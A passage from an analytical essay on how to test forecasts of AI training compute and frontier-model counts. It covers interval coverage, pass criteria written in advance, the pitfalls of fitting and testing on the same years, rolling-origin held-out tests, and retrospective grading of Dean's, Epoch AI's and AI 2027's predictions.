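Excluding the four zero-to-zero cells leaves 20. If the cells were independent and each interval had true coverage c, the probability that all 20 values fall inside their intervals would be c^20. The table also gives c^4, because errors within a year tend to be correlated and there are only four years.

| True coverage of each interval | All inside, 20 independent cells | All inside, 4 independent cells |
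|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 6% |
| 80% | 1% | 41% |
| 90% | 12% | 66% |
| 95% | 36% | 81% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% |

If the 20 cells were independent, we would expect two misses from correct 90% intervals, and all 20 intervals would contain their values only about 12% of the time. Intervals with 99% coverage would do so about 82% of the time, so full coverage would suggest that the intervals are too wide for their label. If there are effectively only four independent tests, full coverage is unsurprising for 90% intervals, but 80% intervals would also achieve it 41% of the time. The true number of independent tests is probably between four and 20. In either case, full coverage cannot show that 90% is the right label.

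As Kumar and Manning claim, wide intervals make the forecasts more likely to contain the actual numbers. A regulator preparing for the upper end of the range may be content with intervals that are too wide, but anyone who needs the probability of a particular count, or wants to compare two models, needs the intervals' stated probabilities to be accurate.

Bank supervisors face the same difficulty with far more data. *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, has supervisors check about 250 trading days and count those on which a bank's loss exceeds the limit that its risk model set for 99% of days. The Committee assumes that the days are independent. If supervisors reject a model after five or more such losses, they wrongly reject an accurate model 10.8% of the time and wrongly accept a model whose limit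 covers only 97% of days 12.8% of the time.

Correct average coverage is also not enough, because a model's intervals could be too wide in quiet years and too narrow in turbulent ones and still cover 90% of outcomes overall. *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) criticises tests that check only average coverage when uncertainty changes over time. With four years of data, a modeller can do little more than look at when the misses occur.

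### A pass criterion to write down first

With only a few observations, a single cut-off will often reject good models or accept bad ones. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* therefore divides results into green, amber and red zones. Amber begins at the smallest number of misses for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and red begins where that chance reaches 99.99%. For 250 days at 99% coverage, zero to four misses are green, five to nine are amber, and ten or more are red.

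The same rule applies to four yearly intervals at 90% coverage. Zero or one miss is green, two is amber, and three or four is red. An accurate model scores green about 95% of the time, but a model with only 50% coverage still scores green 31% of the time. The criterion therefore also needs conditions on level, growth and gain.

For a backcast of the largest released model of each year from 2020 to 2023, anchored in 2024, a modeller could write down these conditions before the run:

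1. **Level:** In every year, the median is within a factor of 3 of the recorded value. Epoch AI's "confident" compute estimates can be wrong by that much themselves.
2. **Growth:** The model's average yearly growth factor from 2020 to 2024 is within a factor of 1.3 of the recorded one. Over four years, an error of 1.3 a year compounds to 2.9, so this agrees with the first condition.
3. **Coverage:** At most one of the four recorded values falls outside its 90% interval. Two misses make the result inconclusive, and three or four are a failure.
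4. **Gain:** The mean interval score, in logarithms, is lower than that of a trend fitted to data from before 2020. The trend starts from the same anchor and has its own 90% intervals.

The backcast passes if it meets all four conditions. If it has two misses but meets the other three conditions, it is inconclusive. Otherwise, it fails. The anchor year does not count. The modeller should save the criterion with the date, the copy of the database and the chosen inputs. For model counts, the equivalent is to score each year's new models at one threshold, which gives one result a year instead of six overlapping ones.

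The factors of 3 and 1.3 are judgements, and another modeller could reasonably choose stricter ones before the run. Under these conditions, the backcast from GPT-4o with 3.4-fold growth passes on growth but fails on level, because its 2023 value is too low by a factor of 4.5.

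## The error of fitting and testing on the same years

Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023 and tested it on 2020 to 2023, so every test year was also a fitting year. Such an in-sample test measures how well a model describes the data used to fit it. Models usually do worse on other years, because fitting adapts them to chance variation in the data as well as to lasting patterns.

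### How the test years shaped the model

The retrodiction depends mainly on two ranges, 0.9 to 1.1 for the allocation gradient (k) and 5% to 50% for the largest-model share (LMS). Kumar and Manning chose the range for k after calculating a value for each of the seven years from 2017 to 2023. They used six values for the LMS because they discounted 2018 as an apparent outlier. Four of the seven values for k and four of the six for the LMS come from the test years.

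The overlap is most direct for the LMS. The upper end of its range was set at 50% to make room for GPT-3's 46% share in 2020, and the lower end was chosen with 2022's 15% in mind. The range was then extended well below 15%, because a very low LMS greatly increases the number of models in the forecast. No test year could therefore have an LMS outside the range.

Some simple probability shows how much this can flatter a model. Suppose the yearly LMS values are independent draws from one distribution. A range from the lowest to the highest of six values contains all six by construction. A seventh value falls inside it only five times in seven, or 71% of the time, because each of the seven is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. The chance that four new values all fall inside is

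(6 × 5) / (10 × 9) = 1/3

since both the lowest and the highest of the ten values must then be among the original six. The same range thus has a coverage of 100% on the old years and an expected coverage of 71% on new ones.

Kumar and Manning's range is safer than this at the bottom but not much safer at the top, because its upper limit of 50% is only slightly above the value for 2020. By the same reasoning, there is a 40% chance that at least one of four new years has a higher value than all six old ones. This would be less likely if LMS is lower in future, as they expect.

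### Did the retrodiction also use the recorded totals?

It is not certain whether the retrodiction took each year's recorded total of training compute as an input, but the published results suggest that it did. Whatever the LMS, the earlier formula for the expected number of models above a threshold, ln(largest run / threshold) / LMS, cannot exceed

total training compute / (2.72 × threshold)

For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the recorded 2023 total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, the maximum is 5 models. Drawing the LMS uniformly between 5% and 50% gives a median of 4.4 and a 90% interval from 0 to 5. The published median is 4, with an interval from 0 to 5. A total twice as large would allow nearly ten models.

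The agreement is looser for 2020, where the formula gives a median of about 2 models above 10^23 FLOP and the published median is 1. A trend line fitted to the totals could also have produced similar results. Extrapolating backwards from the 2023 total at 6.3-fold growth a year gives 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP for 2020, within a fifth of the total implied by GPT-3's share. It therefore remains unclear whether the retrodiction used such a trend line. But the 6.3-fold rate also comes from the years 2017 to 2023, so either way the retrodiction started from information about the totals it was supposed to help explain.

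The backcast did not test the forecast's growth rate. Kumar and Manning assume that AI compute grows 4.1-fold a year after 2024. Applied backwards from the 2023 total, that rate gives 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP for 2020, three times the recorded total. At an LMS of 28%, the median for past years, about six models would then have passed 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2020, but only two are recorded. This doesn't count against using 4.1 for the future, since growth may well slow. But full coverage in 2020 to 2023 is evidence about how the model divides a given total, and hardly any about the growth of that total.

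### Less visible leaks

Information about the test years can also enter a model through choices that do not look like fitting. The choice of anchor year is the most obvious example, because the model matches that year by construction. Kumar and Manning's largest run for 2024 is therefore the same size as GPT-4o, and this match cannot count as a success for the model.

The choice of anchor also leaks information if the modeller makes it after seeing the results. The backcasts from 2024 to 2020 could defensibly use any of four anchors, either of two growth rates for the developer share (1.4 or 1.5), and either of two treatments of run length (constant, or growing 1.4-fold a year), which gives 16 versions. The table shows each version's value for 2020 as a multiple of GPT-3's training compute, with the chip stock growing 2.25-fold a year throughout.

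| Anchor | Share growth 1.4, constant run length | Share growth 1.5, constant run length | Share growth 1.4, longer runs | Share growth 1.5, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's estimated run | 10 | 7.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The results span a factor of 40, and five of the 16 are within 30% of GPT-3's training compute. Three of the four anchors have at least one version within 15%. A modeller who tried all 16 and published the best one could report an error of 5% without having adjusted any parameters in the usual sense. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many versions the modeller tried.

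The choice of years needs the same care. Kumar and Manning begin in 2017 because the Transformer, the architecture behind most frontier models, appeared that year, a reason that does not depend on how well the allocation model fits. Their reason for leaving out 2024 is less independent of the data, because it rests partly on the shortage of small models recorded that year. The reporting lag probably explains most of the shortage. But if developers had shifted their compute towards large models in 2024, the data would have looked much the same, and dropping the year would have removed the evidence against a stable allocation.

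Removing outliers makes the past look more regular, which can make a forecast look more certain than it is. Kumar and Manning removed the AlphaGo systems from the data and then discounted the LMS for 2018. If one year in seven has an unusual LMS, the chance of at least one such year between 2025 and 2028 is 1 − (6/7)^4, or 46%. One unusual year is too little data to estimate that rate well, but a modeller who leaves a year out of the fit should still either widen the forecast range to allow for another such year or explain why there won't be one.

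The form of the equation can also come from the test data. Kumar and Manning based their straight-line allocation on data from seven years, then tested it on four of them. Those four years would have been a harder test for an allocation equation derived from another source, such as developers' budgets.

Several model structures may also fit the same data about equally well. For frontier training compute, Epoch AI compared simple exponential growth with a sudden acceleration, a one-off jump and hyperbolic growth. It found no alternative robustly better than the simple exponential, but could not rule out an acceleration. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, so an exponential and a hyperbolic curve that are hard to tell apart in past data can give very different forecasts.

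### Why a match reveals only the product

A record of training runs reveals only the product of a model's growth factors. Suppose that the world's chip stock grows by a factor a each year and the leading developer's share by a factor b, while everything else stays constant. Then

ln(largest run) = ln(run in the anchor year) + years from the anchor × (ln a + ln b)

The data determine only the sum ln a + ln b, so they identify the product ab but not a and b separately. If the modeller doubles a and halves b, the sum and every value in the backcast stay the same. More years of the same record do not help, because each one adds another measurement of the same sum.

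For example, suppose recorded compute grew 4.5-fold a year. One modeller explains this with a stock that grows 3.0-fold and a share that grows 1.5-fold. Another explains it with a stock that grows 2.25-fold and a share that doubles. Both start from a share of 5% in 2024 and assume that no developer will ever have more than 40% of the world's AI compute. The table shows the developer's compute as a multiple of its 2024 level.

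| Year | Share if it grows 1.5-fold | Compute with stock growth of 3.0 | Share if it doubles | Compute with stock growth of 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 2025 | 7.5% | 4.5 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 2026 | 11% | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| 2027 | 17% | 91 | 40% | 91 |
| 2028 | 25% | 410 | 40% | 205 |
| 2029 | 38% | 1,850 | 40% | 461 |
| 2030 | 40% | 5,800 | 40% | 1,040 |

By 2030 the forecasts differ by a factor of 5.6. The 40% cap is arbitrary, but any cap that both shares reach by 2030 gives the same ratio, because the forecasts then differ only in stock growth.

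The two models give identical backcasts, so they score the same under any scoring rule. They also agree on the developer's compute until the end of 2027, so even three years of new data on that quantity would not distinguish them. Records of other quantities could do so much sooner. When run backwards to 2020, the first model gives a developer share of 1.0% and a stock 81 times smaller than in 2024, while the second gives a share of 0.3% and a stock 26 times smaller. An estimate of the 2020 chip stock accurate to within a factor of 1.5 would be enough to choose between them.

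Compensating errors are hard to detect for the same reason. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) points out that two errors in a model's assumptions may cancel each other out, often with no way for the modeller to know. In the conditional backcast of OpenAI's compute, the stock grew too slowly and the share grew too fast. These offsetting errors were detected only because separate estimates existed for the world's chips.

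Kumar and Manning's sensitivity analyses provide a real example. They reran the forecast with different weights on the two growth rates behind the 4.1, and with a much larger fraction of compute going to training. That fraction, taken from Epoch AI's GATE model, is 90% in 2024 and 2025 and 70% from 2026 to 2028. These changes affect only the years from 2024 onwards, so all five versions share the same retrodiction.

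| Version | Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth weight on past growth (3.7-fold a year) | 150 (88–268) | 64 (34–123) |
| One-quarter weight, the main forecast (4.1-fold) | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| One-third weight (4.4-fold) | 178 (106–305) | 87 (50–152) |
| One-half weight (4.9-fold) | 195 (115–363) | 101 (58–189) |
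| Main growth rate with GATE's training fractions | 221 (132–380) | 105 (59–183) |

The medians for 10^25 FLOP differ by almost half, and the retrodiction gives no reason to prefer any of them. A single later observation distinguishes them better. The version with GATE's training fractions predicts 46 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, with an interval from 36 to 54, but the count of publicly available models was only about 30 in April 2025. Although some models may be missing from that count, the other versions, with medians between 20 and 26, are clearly closer to it.

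The length of training runs raises the same problem, because it cannot grow forever either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power used during frontier training has grown about 2.4-fold a year, almost the same as the 2.3-fold annual growth in the stock of Nvidia chips. The estimate covers 42 language models released since 2020 that ranked in the top five by training compute. If it is right, the largest runs have hardly increased their share of the chips, and the rest of the growth in training compute came from longer training.

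Dividing the 5-fold annual trend in training compute by the 1.4-fold growth in run length gave a higher figure earlier, 3.6-fold a year. If runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 170-fold over four years at that rate and 33-fold at the lower one. Both rates fit the record of training compute, but a record of hardware efficiency could distinguish them. Epoch AI finds that the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year, so computing power can grow 3.6-fold a year only if hardware performs 1.8 times as many operations per watt each year. The lower rate requires only a 1.2-fold annual improvement.

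### The dispute over using data twice

Many scientists hold that data used to build a model cannot also support it. The philosopher John Worrall has defended a version of this view, in which evidence used to set a theory's free parameter supports that value over others, assuming the theory is true, but does not support the theory itself. GPT-3's 46% share would then be a reason to prefer an LMS range that includes 46%, but not to believe the allocation equation.

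Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue against the general rule. They call using the same data for calibration and confirmation "double-counting" and conclude that on a Bayesian account of evidence it is "entirely proper". A Bayesian starts with a probability for each model and for each value of its parameters. The data are more likely under some parameter values than others, and a Bayesian calibrates the model by using these likelihoods to judge which values to prefer. Confirmation uses the same likelihoods, averaged over all the values and weighted by their initial probabilities, to measure how strongly the data support the model as a whole.

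In *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, Werndl compares two base models, the straight line y = mt and the curve y = nt², where m and n are free parameters. Suppose the observations at times 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 6. The line fits them perfectly with m = 2. The best-fitting curve has n = 0.73 and gives about 0.7, 2.9 and 6.6. The observations used to set m therefore also favour the line over the curve, and it would be odd to ignore that support because they were already used for fitting.

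The Bayesian calculation also penalises flexibility. Suppose one model allows growth between 4- and 5-fold a year and another allows anything from 1- to 11-fold, with all values equally likely in each. If recorded growth is 4.5-fold, the narrow model's likelihood is ten times the wide model's, because it concentrated its probability near the recorded value. A model with one adjustable developer share per year spreads its probability over so many possible outcomes that even a perfect match gives it little support.

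This works only if the initial probabilities do not depend on the data. Suppose a modeller narrows the LMS from "anything up to 100%" to "5% to 50%" after seeing the record, then treats the narrower range as the starting point. For each test year, the model appears to gain a factor of 1/0.45, or 2.2, over one that allows any LMS. Over four years the apparent gain is about 24-fold, all from choosing the range after seeing the record. Kumar and Manning make no such calculation, but their LMS range could not serve as the starting point for one.

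The Bayesian defence also does not help to choose between the two models with 4.5-fold growth. Both make the recorded compute equally likely, so a match leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Steele and Werndl do not claim otherwise. They accept that strong claims of confirmation are often unwarranted in climate science, but think it is a mistake to blame double-counting. Other possible reasons they give include doubts about whether past data are relevant to the future and the possibility that every model under consideration is wrong. Both apply to compute forecasts. The chip shortages of 2023 may have little bearing on the limits of 2030, and the true explanation for past growth may not be among the models compared.

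In later work, Steele and Werndl find that whether the same data can be used to both fit and test a model depends on the statistical method. *Model-Selection Theory* calls the usual rule against such double-counting "too crude". But *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016) finds that some methods uphold part of the rule, notably cross-validation, in which the modeller repeatedly fits a model with some data left out and tests it on the omitted data. Using the same years twice can therefore be sound, but it is an error to read the resulting coverage as if it came from new years.

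Oreskes and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which also applies to tests on new data. A correct model's output will match the record, but inferring from a match that the model is correct is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since a different model might have produced the same output. They conclude that observations can confirm a model to some degree but never verify it, and that support grows with the number and diversity of observations.

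Oreskes and colleagues criticise a common practice in groundwater modelling. Modellers adjust a model to one part of the data, compare it with the rest, and call a good match "verification". The first match is usually poor, so they adjust the model again until it fits, which makes the second part of the data part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues describe such a model as having "forced empirical adequacy". A compute modeller who changes the developer share after a poor backcast, then reports the improved match as a test, makes the same error.

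Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the forecasts of such groundwater models with what happened afterwards. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, and some had relied on data from periods too short to show the range of natural conditions. Six yearly values from a period of almost uninterrupted growth are a similarly narrow basis for forecasting compute, and they offer little evidence about how developers divide their compute when chips, money or electricity run short. However, five groundwater studies cannot provide a failure rate for compute forecasts.

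### What a match on fitted years can still do

An in-sample comparison can rule out a model structure that does not fit under any reasonable choice of inputs. For example, if the largest run always takes the same fraction of a chip stock that grows 2.25-fold a year, the backcast for 2020 is 5 to 39 times too high, depending on the anchor, and changing the fraction does not improve it. Either the stock grew faster or some other factor increased.

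The frontier counts rule out another simple structure, in which one run takes at least half of all training compute every year. With k between 0.9 and 1.1, at most about six models could then fall within one order of magnitude of the largest, but the record has 19 for 2021 and 16 for 2022. Failures like these are informative even though the modeller already knew the data, because the model could be fitted to those data and still didn't match them.

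A match can also favour one model over another when the fitted values can be checked. Steele and Werndl discuss climate cases in which support for a model depends on the plausibility of its fitted forcings (outside influences on the climate, such as greenhouse gases). The plausibility of the fitted developer share can be used in the same way here. If company accounts showed that the leading developer had about 1% of the world's AI compute in 2020, the fitted share would be plausible in the model with 3.0-fold stock growth and about three times too small in its rival.

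A modeller who has to reuse the same years should compare the model with several records, such as the chip stock, the leading developer's compute, the largest run and the number of models near it. A model can match the largest run even if it underestimates the chip stock, because it may also overestimate the share of the stock used for that run. Separate estimates of the stock and the share would reveal both errors.

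## Testing on years the model has not seen

In a held-out test, modellers score a model on years whose data they did not use to build or fit it. They can withhold recent years' data, or publish a forecast and wait. Epoch AI withheld recent years in its backtest, and the three forecasts from April and May 2025 are now old enough to compare with what followed.

### Cutoffs and rolling origins

1. Fix a cutoff, such as the end of 2020.
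2. Collect only the data, estimates and growth rates that existed on that date.
3. Fit the model to them, including its parameter ranges and the choice of outliers.
4. Forecast the following years and save the result.
5. Score the forecast against the record, using a criterion written down beforehand.
6. Move the cutoff forward by a year and repeat.
7. Average the errors separately for each horizon, the time between the cutoff and the year being forecast.

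Forecasters call the cutoff the origin. A rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test with successive origins. *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) compares this method with tests that use a single fixed origin. A fixed origin yields only one forecast for each horizon, so an unusual starting year can distort the whole result.

Yearly cutoffs from 2019 to 2023, with outcomes up to 2024, give 15 forecasts: five for one year ahead, four for two years ahead, and so on down to one for five years ahead. These are not independent tests, because forecasts from the same cutoff share a starting level and all five forecasts for 2024 are compared with the same recorded value.

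The table shows this procedure applied to a simple trend for the largest model released so far, leaving out AlphaGo. The forecast from 2020 starts from GPT-3 and uses the 6.9-fold yearly growth of the top ten models up to June 2020. The later forecasts start from Gemini Ultra and use the 4.2-fold yearly growth since 2018. The recorded value for 2025 is the training compute of Grok 4, the largest known run.

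| Cutoff (end of year) | Forecast for end of | Forecast (FLOP) | Recorded (FLOP) | Error (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2023 | 9.9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | +0.29 |
| 2020 | 2024 | 6.8 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | +1.13 |
| 2020 | 2025 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | +0.97 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | +0.62 |
| 2023 | 2025 | 8.8 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | +0.25 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | −0.38 |

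The two one-year forecasts miss in opposite directions, because no recorded release in 2024 exceeded Gemini Ultra and the record then grew tenfold in 2025. How accurate the trend appears therefore depends on which forecast is tested. The forecast from 2023 to 2025 is accurate to within a factor of two, while the forecast from 2020 to 2024 is too high by a factor of 14.

A compute-allocation model should do better than this trend from the same cutoffs. Dean published his growth factors in April 2025, with knowledge of the preceding years, so they cannot be used in the comparison for any earlier cutoff. To test a supply model from the end of 2020, a modeller would have to work out what an informed person would have assumed then about chip production.

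### The data available at the cutoff

The table above is not a strict held-out test either, because both growth rates come from a 2024 Epoch AI analysis. The second rate is based on data up to May 2024, five months after one of the cutoffs.

Today's database with the later years deleted still differs from the database that existed at the earlier date. Some older models were added only after collecting enough citations, so the remaining entries partly reflect which work later turned out to matter, and a forecaster in 2020 did not know that.

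Many compute estimates are also newer than the models they describe. When Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from benchmark scores, it compares the model only with models of known compute that are at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024. An estimate for a model released in early 2024 can therefore depend on models that came out later.

Estimates of a model's training compute also change. Kumar and Manning cite two public models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. Epoch AI's later list also has two, xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Epoch AI has therefore presumably lowered its estimate for one of the original two. A test that used the later list with an April cutoff would give the forecaster an estimate that nobody had at the time.

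The best remedy is to use a copy of the database saved at the cutoff. Without one, the modeller can truncate the current version, but should say so, because the result will probably look better than a real forecast would have. Epoch AI lets users download several of its datasets, so anyone planning a test for 2027 can save copies now.

### Epoch AI's backtest

Epoch AI extrapolated to 2024 from its data through the end of 2019, and again from its data through the end of 2022. It then compared the predicted and recorded numbers of new models at the four highest compute thresholds. The average error was 8.5 models with the 2019 cutoff and 5 with the 2022 cutoff. Epoch AI concludes that its projections to 2030 are "in the right ballpark".

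These errors are hard to judge without the counts behind them. In Kumar and Manning's record, 25 new models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2023, 11 exceeded 10^24 and 4 exceeded 10^25. An error of 5 models would be a fifth of the count at 10^23 and more than the entire count at 10^25. The averages also don't show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

Still, the extrapolation probably did much better than assuming no change. No recorded model had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2022, but Kumar and Manning cite 24 by the end of 2024, about 20 of them new that year. A forecast of no change from 2022 would have missed these models, whereas the extrapolation's average error across four thresholds was 5. However, the 24 may include models outside the data on notable models that Epoch AI used.

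The two forecasts test the model on only one year, 2024. When Epoch AI published them in May 2025, its record for 2024 was probably missing some small models, which would make an accurate forecast look too high. Epoch AI suggests that the larger error came from both the longer horizon and the absence of models like GPT-3 from the 2019 data, but the test cannot separate these explanations because the forecast with the longer horizon also had the earlier cutoff. Two-year forecasts from 2019, 2020 and 2021 would help, because the cutoff would change while the horizon stayed the same.

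The backtest also did not test the supply part of the model, because it extrapolated training compute from its past trend instead of calculating it from hardware investment. A full test from 2019 would have had to forecast the cost of the largest cluster in 2024 using only what was known about AI budgets in 2019.

This matters more for some uses of the projection than for others. Investment is the most uncertain part of the supply calculation. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from $30 billion (conservative) to $1 trillion (aggressive), a factor of about 33, compared with 3 to 10 for hardware efficiency and training time. But the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends less on investment than on the total number of models and how compute is distributed among them. The backtest therefore gives some support to the projected counts, but almost none to the projected $200 billion cluster.

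### Separating wrong inputs from a wrong structure

In an unconditional test, the model forecasts its own inputs, such as the chip stock. A conditional test, like the earlier one of OpenAI's compute, uses the recorded inputs and scores only the rest of the model. Running both tests on the same forecast helps locate an error. If the unconditional test misses the recorded result but the conditional test matches it, the forecast inputs were wrong. If both miss by about the same amount, the error is in the rest of the model.

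Climate scientists have used this method on old projections. A climate model takes future greenhouse gas concentrations as an input and calculates the warming they cause, so a projection can fail because emissions grew more slowly than expected, even if the model's physics was right. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. It found that 10 were consistent with observed warming over time. When it compared warming per unit of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, 14 were consistent with observations.

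The second comparison corrects for wrong inputs. James Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, showed too much warming, largely because his main scenario had too much growth in methane and ozone-depleting chemicals. The relation between forcing and warming in his model was much closer to what happened.

For training compute, the chip stock and the developer share play the role of the forcing, and the steps from a company's chips to its largest run play the role of the climate's response. In logarithms, the error splits into a sum:

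error in largest run = error in stock + error in share + error in the remaining steps

The remaining steps are the fraction used for training, the part of that fraction that goes into a single run, utilisation and duration. This split needs records of the stock and the share that are not derived from the largest run.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI might transform the economy shows how much one input can matter. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review in which the writer Scott Alexander compared each of her inputs with the record. She was close on spending and on computing per dollar, and left out growth in the length of training runs. But she put algorithmic progress (the improvement in what a given amount of compute can achieve) at 30% a year, whereas Alexander puts it at 200%. Compounded over five years, the resulting gains differ by a factor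 of 65. An overall score would have hidden both her good forecast of the data-centre boom and the input that made the forecast fail.

### Dean's forecast and the supply of 2025

Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million by then. The table compares more of his figures with later estimates from Epoch AI. OpenAI's average assumes steady growth between its year-end values. For Google, Meta and xAI, the forecast is the sum of Dean's figure for the end of 2024 and the purchases he expected in 2025.

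| Quantity | Forecast by Dean | Later estimate | Forecast divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold; 12–16 million operating | 0.9; 1.1–1.5 |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1-fold | About 3-fold | 0.7 |
| OpenAI's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e | 1.1 |
| Google's chips, end of 2025 | 4.0 million H100e | About 5 million H100e sold | 0.8 |
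| Meta's chips, end of 2025 | 2.7 million H100e | 2.3 million H100e | 1.2 |
| xAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.5 million H100e | 0.6 million H100e | 2.4 |
| Largest run by May 2025 | 1 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok-3) | 2.2 |
| Largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 8 |

Dean's forecast of the stock was close for the end of 2025 because two errors nearly cancelled. His estimate for the end of 2024 was too high and the growth he forecast was too slow, so the errors may not cancel for much longer. Dean forecast 40 million H100e for the end of 2026, but the total will be about 52 million if the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 grows 2.6-fold, the yearly growth in compute capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

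The forecast horizon was also short. Dean published in April 2025 and based his forecast of the large companies' purchases on spending they had already announced. This method worked well for Google and Meta but badly for xAI, whose announced $30 billion of spending on AI servers led him to expect more than twice the compute it had at the end of the year. The differences of 10 or 20% in the table mean little, because the estimates are uncertain and the definitions of the H100e differ slightly. Epoch AI compares chips by 8-bit operations, while Dean's chip forecasts use 16-bit performance.

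The forecast of OpenAI's compute was fairly accurate. Dean expected spending of $12.5 billion in one table and $16 billion in another, and Epoch AI cites press reports of $16 billion. For July 2025 to February 2026, the training period of his Agent-1, he forecast that the leading company would have 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.62 million. OpenAI averaged about 1.4 million H100e over that period if its compute grew steadily between Epoch AI's year-end estimates and about 4-fold a year afterwards.

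Entering 1.4 million H100e instead of Dean's own value makes the test conditional on OpenAI's compute. With 40% used for training, 30% utilisation and eight months of running time, the result is

1.4 million × 40% × 10^15 × 30% × 2.1 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

The original inputs gave 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP, an error of 0.91 OOM against Grok 4. Correcting the supply and the share removes only 0.06 OOM of that error. Unless OpenAI did a much larger run than anyone has reported, the other 0.85 OOM comes from how the company used its chips. A run the size of Grok 4 would have taken about 6% of OpenAI's compute over those eight months, but Dean assigned 40%.

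Other evidence points to the same step. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference (running finished models, mostly for customers). Dean had expected external deployment to take 30% and research experiments only 5%. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You describes AI companies as "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic adds that a company needs such experiments before it commits to a long and costly training run.

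A company might also have hesitated to start a run as large as those forecast because it would have taken up so much of its compute. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10^27 FLOP occupies about 320,000 H100 equivalents for four months. OpenAI had about 386,000 at the end of 2024, so the run would have left little for customers or experiments. By mid-2025, the same run would have needed roughly 40% of OpenAI's compute.

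More plausible fractions would bring the forecast close to Grok 4's training compute. If final training runs took 20% of OpenAI's compute and the largest run took a third of that, as in Dean's description of 2024, the forecast would be about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. But choosing those values now means fitting the model to the outcome, so the values would need a test on later runs.

The record also casts doubt on the model's structure. Dean derives the largest run from the leading company's compute, but xAI trained Grok-3 and Grok 4, and Epoch AI ranks it last of the five developers it covers, with about a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. A company with less compute can train a larger model by putting a larger share of its chips into one run. The ranking of runs may also reflect how much each company discloses, since Epoch AI based its estimate for Grok-3 on published details and statements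 from xAI, while OpenAI has published far less about its runs.

### The grading of AI 2027

AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, reached a similar conclusion about the forecast's compute figures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) rates growth in compute as mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. The organisation's best guess is that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it reports "extremely wide uncertainty".

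The AI Futures Project expresses its grades as a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Quantitative progress ran at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace when averaged by category, and at 75% when averaged over the 15 individual predictions. Seven of the 15 concern compute, so the higher average is consistent with compute having kept closer to the forecast than the other measures. The AI Futures Project was grading a scenario it had published, so it had an interest in the result, but it released the individual grades in a spreadsheet that others can check.

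*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later grading, puts overall progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. It does not settle the question of the largest run because it removed the compute predictions for late 2025. It also left out the forecast for the largest Chinese company's compute because there was too little data.

### The forecasts of model counts

Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2024 comes closer to a held-out test than their retrodiction does. They did not fit their model to data from 2024, although they set the size of that year's largest training run. The forecast is 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year, and they cite a recorded count of 24.

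The predicted count depends on both how compute is divided among models and how fast the total grows, so the match tests both. If the 2023 total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP grew 4.1-fold, GPT-4o used about 7% of the 2024 total. The earlier formula then gives about 19 new models above the threshold, and adding the four from 2023 makes 23. Growth of 2.25-fold would give about 15 models in all, and growth of 6.3-fold about 34. The recorded count of 24 is therefore some evidence that the total grew about 4-fold.

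However, Kumar and Manning also put GPT-4o's share of recorded training compute in 2024 at about 10%, which implies a total of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, only 2.8 times the 2023 total. The 2024 data were incomplete, so missing models probably explain part of the difference, but the count and the total imply different growth rates.

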